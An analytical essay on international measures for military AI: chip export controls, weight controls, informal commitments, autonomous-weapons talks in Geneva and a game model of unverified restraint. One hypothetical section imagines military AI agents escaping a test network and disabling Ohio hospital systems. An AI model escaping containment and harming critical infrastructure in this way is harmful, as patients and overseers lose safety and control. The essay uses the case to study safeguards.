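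Export controls can hold China back in AI only if they reduce the computing power its companies can use and less computing power makes their AI worse. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than for the second.

Smuggling weakens the controls but has probably not made them ineffective. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4 per cent of CNAS's best guess for 2024.

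China has much less computing power than the United States. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners may be better at hiding their clusters. The figures also count clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia used mainly by Chinese customers counts as Malaysian.

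Estimates of China's own chip production differ even more. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Some of this output relies on foreign processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the processors inside Huawei's AI chips for a customer that concealed its link to Huawei. Huawei could keep using this stock after TSMC stopped deliveries.

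The controls have most clearly affected chip manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from delivering any to China. Chinese factories have had to use older machines and print each layer in several steps, which costs more and spoils more chips. The control works well because there is only one supplier, and the machine is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by ASML.

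Chinese companies have also described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The renting of chips in Malaysia also suggests a shortage, since companies would hardly have bothered if they could have bought the chips at home. But in that case the controls moved the computing to another country and may have reduced it only slightly.

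By 2026, Beijing's own decisions were causing some of China's chip shortage. It kept out H200s that Washington had agreed to sell, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong are more than four times the best estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a year. The controls may have persuaded Beijing that it could not depend on American suppliers. But China had already set itself the goal of making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. The controls therefore did not create that policy, though they probably made it more urgent.

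The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly small. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The controls did not necessarily cause this lag. American companies started earlier, had more money and attracted researchers from around the world, including China, so they might well have led without any controls.

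Export controls on chips may be working even if the gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. A company with fewer chips can learn from published research, make its training more efficient, or train its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models for this purpose. Such methods keep the best models close in quality even if one country has far more computing power. The shortage may instead limit, for example, how many customers a Chinese company can serve or how many AI agents an army can run at once.

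On this evidence, the controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive in China and have hampered its chip factories. They have probably slowed its AI companies somewhat, but nobody has convincingly separated that effect from the American head start. Their effect on military AI is even less clear, since a modest targeting program needs too little computing power for the controls to matter much.

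### Why model weights are harder to control

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control their export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That much training would take 10,000 H100 chips more than nine months if each sustained about 400 trillion operations a second.

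Chips are much easier to keep from a buyer than model weights. A few factories make the chips, and each sale involves a physical delivery that customs officers can inspect. A smuggler has to obtain and move every chip, whereas copying weights costs almost nothing. A theft of weights may also go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

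A licence requirement restrains companies that want to obey the law but does not stop thieves, so protecting weights depends mainly on computer security. It also has no effect on published weights, which anyone can download. The 2025 rule did not cover these, and Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. A threshold based on training operations also becomes less effective as developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and officials cannot tell from a file of weights how many operations went into it.

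Péczeli suggests controls on trained models and training data for specific military uses. These narrower controls would interfere less with civilian trade, but officials would find it just as hard to detect when someone sends the files.

The United States never enforced its control on model weights and formally removed it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. That rule is still meant to control AI models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the preamble that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre's customer, from any country, is using the chips to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

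## Where the categories overlap and how to tell them apart

Péczeli's five categories overlap because they describe different aspects of a measure. "Political commitment" describes its form, a promise without legal force. "Risk reduction" and "confidence-building" describe its purpose, and "export control" describes its means, denying a buyer something. A norm is a standard that many governments share, whether it began as a promise, a UN resolution or a habit. One measure can therefore belong to several categories. For example, a promise without legal force that is meant to build confidence is both a political commitment and a confidence-building measure, and it can become a norm if many governments adopt it.

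The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles fits four of the five categories. States join it by making a political commitment. They then notify one another before launches, a confidence-building measure that reduces the risk that a radar crew will mistake a space launch for an attack. Supporters of the Code also want advance notice to become a norm for countries outside it, such as China. The Code is linked to the fifth category, export controls, because members of the Missile Technology Control Regime wrote the first draft.

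### Four questions

Four questions make the differences clearer: what the state supplies, whose consent it needs, what would count as a breach, and what would happen after one. The table lists the usual answers.

| Category | What the state supplies | Whose consent it needs | What counts as a breach | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Restraint, or another promised act | Its own, and its partner's if they negotiate a text | Breaking the promise | The partner protests or drops its own promise |
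| Norm | A standard of conduct | No particular state's, but many have to accept the standard | Conduct that other states consider wrong, whoever is responsible | Criticism, joint accusations and sometimes sanctions |
| Risk reduction | A safeguard | Its own for its own systems, and both governments' for a shared line | Often nothing, since a safeguard can fail but nobody has promised that it will work | Repairs |
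| Confidence-building measure | Information | That of the states exchanging it | A missing, late or false report | Suspicion, and less information in return |
| Export control | Denial of goods, software or knowledge | Its own, and other suppliers' if they sell the same item, but not the buyer's | A transfer without a licence | Fines or prison for the exporter |

The best guide to a measure's category is usually what the state supplies. If the state supplies two things, it is often clearer to treat them as two measures in one document. For example, a government might promise to keep its satellites away from a rival's and also to announce when it moves them. It could then keep either promise without keeping the other.

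Governments can strengthen their own safeguards or restrict exports without another state's consent, so they can act even when relations are too poor for talks. Whether a state can breach a measure determines what a rival may expect of it. If the United States lets a backup communications link decay, China may be worse off in a crisis, but it has no grounds for complaint. Members of the Hague Code, however, can object if Russia leaves a launch out of the notices it gives under the code.

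Péczeli classifies public red lines as risk reduction, which describes their purpose well. But their method is closer to deterrence than to a safeguard such as a spare satellite link. A state announces how it would respond if a rival crossed a line the rival never agreed to, and it backs the announcement with a threat.

### Three hard cases

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, discuss the US-China incident channel as part of efforts at AI risk reduction. Lonergan, in War on the Rocks, calls it confidence-building, not arms control, and puts the 1963 hotline in the same group. Bessent has described aims that fit both labels. In September he spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", which is the aim of a confidence-building measure. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),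 he said the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is closer to risk reduction.

Asking what would count as a breach of the September agreement helps classify its channel. The agreement does not specify which incidents the governments must report, so neither would break it by staying silent. For now, the channel is mainly a safeguard that they may use but don't have to. Regular reports would make it a fuller confidence-building measure.

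Whether a communication channel between two governments is classed as risk reduction or confidence-building affects how to judge it. If the channel carried no messages for five years and then prevented a counterattack, it would have succeeded as risk reduction, but it would have failed as a confidence-building measure for those five years because neither government would have learned anything about the other through it.

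**A unilateral pledge that others copy.** When the United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, it made a political commitment that applied only to itself. The 37 governments that followed made their own commitments. These pledges alone don't create a norm, because each government could keep its promise without expecting the others to do the same. Another Indian strike on a satellite would be the best test of whether a norm exists. India has made no pledge, so it would break no promise, but widespread condemnation would show that governments had come to apply the rule to everyone.

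A government can also intend a text to set a norm from the start. The United States set out practices for itself in its 2023 declaration on military AI and hoped other countries would join. Péczeli classifies the declaration as a norm rather than a unilateral commitment, which makes sense because it sets a general standard for how armed forces should use AI.

Two missile launch notices with the same wording can have different standing. A US notice to Russia of a long-range missile test fulfils a binding 1988 agreement, so it is a formal measure. A Japanese notice under the Hague Code fulfils a political commitment. China's notice to Washington in September 2024 fulfilled no known promise, and China could omit the next one without breaking a commitment. All three supply information and build some confidence, but only the first two give the recipient a right to expect another. The Biden administration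 proposed a formal notification system for the five permanent members of the Security Council, which would have given China a duty to notify.

### The UNIDIR toolbox

Persi Paoli and colleagues, in their study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sort the tools of arms control differently, into four main groups: treaties and other international instruments, controls, voluntary measures, and confidence-building measures.

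| Measure | Péczeli's category | UNIDIR's group |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty | Formal arms control, outside the five | International instruments |
| A limit on chip exports | Export controls | Controls |
| A national directive on autonomous weapons | No obvious place | Controls |
| The UN's eleven cyber norms | Norms | Voluntary measures |
| A technical standard for explaining an AI system's output | No obvious place | Voluntary measures |
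| A backup link for nuclear communications | Risk reduction | No obvious place |
| The Hague Code's launch notices | Confidence-building measures | A "bridge" between voluntary and confidence-building measures |

UNIDIR groups measures mainly by the kind of instrument and who makes it. Its groups leave more room for engineers, companies and standards bodies. For instance, if an army could show in a crisis that its system met an agreed standard for explaining its output, a rival would learn something useful without a long technical discussion. The toolbox also includes technical controls, such as a built-in switch that lets an operator shut down a system. A diplomat who looked only for agreements between governments might miss these.

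Péczeli starts from the ways a new technology could lead to nuclear war and looks for a tool to block each one. Her scheme is better at showing what a state can do on its own to protect itself. UNIDIR's toolbox has no separate group for risk reduction and treats preventing escalation as one aim of confidence-building.

The categories in the UNIDIR scheme also overlap. A government's rules for testing military AI are a national control, but Persi Paoli and colleagues also recommend publishing such rules to build confidence. Their toolbox is probably more useful for choosing who should draft a measure, while Péczeli's categories, with the four questions added, are better for working out what a rival can expect from it.

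### An accident in a hospital network

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes Kyle Chan's example of an accidental AI cyberattack on a hospital. Suppose a Chinese military laboratory is training AI agents to defend medical computers, and one Friday evening a badly configured server lets them out of the test network. The agents reach a group of hospitals in Ohio, mistake the hospitals' security software for an intruder, and disable it along with the patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals. By midnight American investigators have traced the agents to a server that the Chinese military has used before.

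| Category | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Beijing promises not to attack hospitals and orders its units to keep agents off live networks | No direct effect, since nobody decided to attack | Washington cites the promise and asks for an explanation |
| Norm | Officers learn that hospitals are off limits | Other governments expect Beijing to stop the agents once it knows about them | Governments judge how Beijing responded |
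| Risk reduction | The laboratory isolates its tests and installs a shutdown switch, and the hospitals keep offline records | Staff use the switch and the records, and American officers must approve any counterattack | Both countries fix the faults |
| Confidence-building measure | The governments exchange regular reports of escaped agents | Beijing reports the escape and identifies the servers | Beijing shares its logs for comparison with the hospitals' |
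| Export control | The United States denies the laboratory advanced chips | No effect | Washington considers blacklisting the laboratory |

Only the safeguards would help patients much that night. A good shutdown switch might end the attack in minutes, and offline records would let some operations go ahead. The chip controls would probably not have prevented the accident, because a few agents can run on modest hardware.

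Whether Beijing had broken a promise would depend on the wording. If it had promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" attacks on hospitals, the escape would not be a breach. A promise covering every intrusion would be easier to apply, but it would treat a careless government like a hostile one.

The escape itself does not break the UN cyber norm on critical infrastructure, because nobody intended the damage. But the UN norm on territory could apply once Beijing knows about the agents, and another asks states to respond when a victim requests help against an attack on critical infrastructure. If Washington sends Beijing the server's address at midnight and the agents are still running at noon, Beijing can no longer say it did not know. American officials would have a specific request to make over the incident channel, and other governments could judge whether Beijing had met it.

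Persi Paoli and colleagues explain why such an accident is hard to classify. Armed forces usually associate safety with accidents and stability with deliberate escalation. AI blurs this distinction because a system can escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. In Ohio, a safety failure becomes a stability problem when American officers start to wonder whether China has begun an attack.

Blacklisting the laboratory could make the next accident worse. If Beijing reports an escape within an hour and Washington responds by cutting off the laboratory's suppliers, other laboratories will have a reason to hide their accidents. Washington could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the accident, but it would still be under pressure at home to punish someone, particularly if patients had died.

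### How the measures support one another

A promise is easier to believe when the government that made it also gives notice of events that might look like a breach. Suppose the United States and China had agreed on keep-out zones for satellites, and a Chinese satellite with a failing engine drifted towards the boundary of one. A warning a day earlier, with a predicted path that American trackers could check, would make it more plausible that the drift was an accident.

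The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI has no such support. Incident reports could reveal cases in which human control had failed, although they would not prove that a person had approved every major operation. A government that promised human control and reported a few failures would be more convincing than one that made the same promise and reported none.

Agreed rules also give officials something to discuss. At maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the American and Chinese armed forces reviewed how both had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They could compare particular encounters with those rules. The AI dialogue has no comparable rules yet, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most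 realistic goal for November was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI.

Measures can also interfere with each other. Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software could have delayed researchers warning a foreign company about a flaw. A broad export control on AI agents could also delay American engineers trying to help a Chinese hospital remove one from its systems. An exemption for emergencies would have to be in place beforehand, because a licence that takes weeks to get is useless during an attack.

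### Chip controls and talks in November 2026

Export controls could undermine the other measures by angering a rival so much that it stops talking, or help them by giving it a reason to negotiate. A small test of both ideas came on 16 November 2026, when the United States announced new limits on China's access to AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The rule does not seem to have badly soured relations. If it had, Beijing would probably have cancelled meetings, as it did with the naval talks in 2022, but the maritime talks began two days after the announcement. The Straits Times reports that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport. China's account of the summit also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

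China objected to the rule and threatened countermeasures. It could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled on 27 November. These materials are used in chips, satellites and military equipment. But on 24 November its commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

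Beijing had its own reasons for restraint, including Xi's desire for stable relations with Washington before a party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says China is "compartmentalising" the chip dispute by keeping it separate from the trade truce, but retains a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

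Keeping the subjects separate may be difficult for the AI dialogue. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, explained Beijing's patience partly by saying that American agencies have "different practices". But The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the US side of the AI dialogue. Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a dispute over chips could stop it more easily than it could stop military talks. The apparent lack of published results from the November round could have many causes, so it is not good evidence that the chip rule did damage.

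The evidence that the rule gave Washington leverage is weaker. Péczeli thinks the United States will probably need leverage to get Russia and China to negotiate. She notes that the United States leads in advanced chips, while Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster. In principle, each side could offer restraint where it is ahead. But Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue and in September to set up the incident channel, so the November rule cannot have produced either agreement.

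The older chip controls might have made Beijing more willing to talk, but Washington does not seem to have offered to relax them in return for military restraint. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the September talks on incident alerts did not include chip controls. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI was not a new concession either.

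The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* points out that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders. This could be a bargaining tactic, but it would work only if Beijing believed that a concession would bring relief. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China needed to stop a spiral of further controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option" for this. On this view, the rule made Beijing more eager to talk to Trump, but mainly about chips.

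China's minerals ban shows more clearly how denial can become leverage. Beijing imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to American chip controls, suspended it as part of a truce in November 2025, and has now extended the suspension by only two months, so Washington knows what it would lose and when. Chinese export controls also helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. But that leverage won concessions on trade, and neither country has yet used export controls to obtain a limit on military AI.

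American leverage may also be weaker than the lead in chips suggests. VOA reports that the former US official Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits now.

It is too early to say how Beijing will respond once the rule takes full effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Existing data centres have until about mid-February to obtain licences, so Chinese companies may not feel the full loss until after both the minerals suspension and the trade truce are due to expire. If Beijing then cancels the AI dialogue but keeps the maritime talks, that would be a good reason to move the incident channel out of the trade consultations.

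## Whether informal measures prepare a treaty or replace it

Supporters of informal measures often present them as preparation for a treaty. Governments that keep a promise for several years learn what it means in practice and how far they can trust one another, and they get used to observing it. A treaty can then make what they already do legally binding. Critics expect informal measures to replace a treaty instead. A powerful state gives up little by signing a declaration, and it can then tell campaigners and weaker states that it has dealt with the problem, which reduces the pressure for a binding limit.

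Historical cases are easy to misread on this question. If a treaty follows an informal measure, the same change in states' interests may have produced both. It is even harder to show that an informal measure prevented a treaty, because that requires showing that the key states would otherwise have accepted one.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Many of his advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that such weapons would give smaller countries a cheap means of mass killing.

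Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that July, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, which the United States would not accept. The Soviets dropped that demand in March 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's promise made the treaty easier for the United States to accept, because it no longer had a biological weapons programme to protect. It is unclear whether the promise also prompted the Soviet concession.

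The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a right to inspect. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drugs agency. In April 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons too.

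Nixon's renunciation is good evidence that a promise can make a treaty easier to reach. But the treaty did not make states more likely to comply. The United States destroyed its stocks after a promise with no legal force, while the Soviet Union broke a binding treaty that it had helped to write. The treaty was still useful because it now commits more than 180 states that Nixon's announcement did not affect. The case does not show that the renunciation kept negotiators from securing an inspection system, because Moscow was refusing foreign inspectors in those years anyway.

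### Nuclear tests

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and outlined a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. Each government announced its own suspension without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

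The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. It had evidently been preparing while its diplomats negotiated, and the next March President John F. Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But in June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

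The talks during the moratorium had stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can resemble an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided the dispute by excluding underground tests and banning only the kinds each government could detect with its own instruments. Eisenhower had proposed a similar compromise in April 1959, five months into the moratorium.

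The three governments learned from those years of talks which tests they could monitor, which supports the view that informal measures prepare treaties. The moratorium itself may have contributed little, and its collapse damaged trust. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public alarm about radioactive fallout also pushed the governments towards agreement, and a single case is not enough to separate these causes.

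After the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963, fallout declined and protests dwindled, but testing continued. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in total, about two-thirds of them after signing. Governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Critics of informal measures can cite this history to show that a limited measure can satisfy the public too early, but because the 1963 measure was itself a treaty, it shows that binding measures carry the same risk.

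### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Whether armies already use these weapons is disputed. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports experts' view that there is no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports of their deployment.

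The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol that all the others want. They last adopted one in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The consensus rule can also help governments that want stricter law. In 2011 about 50 states rejected a CCW protocol on cluster bombs because it was weaker than the ban many of them had concluded outside the convention in 2008.

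A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. By 2019 it had agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In 2023 it received the task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could therefore work on the same text.

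On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted these elements by consensus. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, causing loss of life. The text calls for control and human judgment to ensure that armed forces comply with the law, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out ethical considerations and any requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable.

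An agreed definition can also hide a disagreement. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers those "operating together" with it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording is looser. In a military network, one sensor may find the target in one attack and a different sensor in the next, so it isn't always possible to tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. A sensor that only sometimes feeds data to an autonomous missile might then need the legal review that many states must give new weapons. Negotiators writing a treaty would probably have to reopen the question.

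### The arguments over binding rules

The United States says that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons, and it prefers guidelines to a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey broadly agree. International humanitarian law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use.

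The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, gives both sides' reasoning in more detail. Russia saw no convincing case for banning or restricting the weapons in advance. It argued that they could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States wanted more time for legal and technical questions, such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also suggested that governments voluntarily share how they apply the law, to build confidence and provide material for an eventual instrument.

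The plan that the United States brought to Geneva in November would have taken five years and produced only non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK, even though the American argument sounds like a case for using informal measures to prepare a treaty.

Singapore made a stronger argument for patience at the September meeting. It shares the aim of binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out.

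The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It told the September meeting that the experts' text mostly recalls general principles and does not give developers and soldiers the specific guidance they need. Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Norway and the Red Cross argued that states could settle the open questions during negotiations rather than beforehand. A News reports that the UN human rights office fears that without a ban, weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals.

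Supporters of a treaty seem to be right that existing law leaves open the important question of whether human control and judgment are required. Bruun and colleagues explain that Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross believe the law already implies this requirement, while the United States regards human control and judgment only as useful ways to comply. Two armies could therefore both claim to follow the law even if one let its weapons choose targets with far less supervision than the other.

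Governments have sometimes added a specific ban even when general law already applied. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before armies had begun to use them widely. The US Defense Department had renounced such lasers six weeks earlier, so an informal step again came just before a treaty. But blinding lasers offered armies little they could not get from other weapons, while autonomous weapons could let them fight faster and with fewer soldiers.

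### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. In November, midway through the CCW's review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The group's wider count is 130 countries, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

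The conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding, without support from any other state, that observers speak only at the end. Under a proposal by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, states would have negotiated for 15 days in each of the next two years and produced a draft protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes to the wording. Løvold favours a treaty, but the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that the conference president, Julien Thöni, also said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

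| Date | What the draft would have the experts do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol |
| 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Night of 20–21 November | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
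| 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both are accurate, because the mandate allows a treaty but any party can block one.

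So far the talks have done much more to draft the language of a treaty than to persuade the most powerful states to accept one. The experts' text gives negotiators a definition and a structure they did not have in 2014. But the United States, which voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2024, voted against the next two. Turkey accepted the experts' text but insisted that their work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript of their final day. If other governments take the same view, an agreed text may remain informal indefinitely.

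There is also some evidence that the talks have delayed action elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues found that states were cautious in other forums while they waited for the experts to finish in 2026, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028. States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on land mines and cluster bombs did before concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008. They could also use the General Assembly, which can decide by majority.

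A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states could bind its members within a few years and might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere, but the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out. The consensus rule has therefore probably delayed such a treaty, but it is much less likely to have prevented one that those two states would have joined. Willing states must still choose between a treaty without them and waiting for consensus. Voluntary texts such as those of the REAIM summits do not change this choice, because a state can endorse them and still oppose a treaty.

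### A treaty or rules of behaviour in space

Informal restraint in space once led to a treaty unusually quickly. In October 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so. The Outer Space Treaty made the rule binding in 1967. The informal measure and the treaty covered the same act and the same powers, so this is one of the clearest cases of one preparing the other. Both steps were easy, however, because neither power wanted such weapons very much.

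Later efforts have split over what form new rules should take. In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty to ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites, and they revised it in 2014. The draft would not stop a state from developing ground-based missiles that could hit a satellite. The United States and its allies reject it and prefer rules of behaviour, such as the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests. The European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct for space in 2008, but talks on it failed in New York in 2015. Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wanted formal negotiations under a UN mandate instead.

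In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had recently accused Russia of developing such a weapon to attack satellites. Russia denied it and argued that the resolution should cover every kind of weapon in space. Its own draft failed the following month, with seven votes for and seven against.

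Russia's support for a binding treaty seems to depend more on whose weapons it would limit than on a general preference for law, so years of voluntary cooperation may not change its position. Russia demands a binding treaty on weapons in space, where a treaty could restrict American plans for missile interceptors in orbit, but would not accept even the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons, which could help its own army. The United States opposes a binding treaty in both cases.

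The UN has since merged its discussions of a space treaty and rules of behaviour into one working group, due to finish in 2028. The group decides by consensus, so Russia can block a report that offers only rules of behaviour, and the United States can block one that calls for a treaty.

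## When non-binding measures work without verification

When a promise has no legal force or inspections behind it, a government will keep it only while doing so seems worth more than breaking it. A simple game illustrates what this depends on. Its numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

### A game of restraint

Two rival states promise not to do something, such as attack each other's satellites, and in each round, which might be a year, each chooses whether to keep the promise. While both keep it, each receives a payoff of R per round. A state that cheats receives a higher payoff, T, in that round, because its rival cannot react until the next one. The rival catches the cheating with probability q, in which case restraint collapses and both receive a lower payoff, P, in every later round. States care less about the future than the present, so each values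 the next round at a fraction, d, of the current one.

A state that cheats once gains T − R. If it is caught, it loses R − P in every later round, which is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. It will keep its promise if this loss, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is at least as large as the gain. Restraint therefore holds if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

Suppose R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9. The loss from getting caught is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1, or 18. If T is 5, cheating gains 2, and a detection probability of 2/18, or 0.11, is enough to deter it. If T is 20, the probability has to be 0.94. If T is 25, it would have to be 1.22, which is impossible, so the state cheats even if it is certain to get caught. The table also varies the other two quantities.

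| Situation (R = 3) | T | P | d | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small temptation | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Large temptation | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Overwhelming temptation | 25 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.22 (impossible) |
| Short relationship | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
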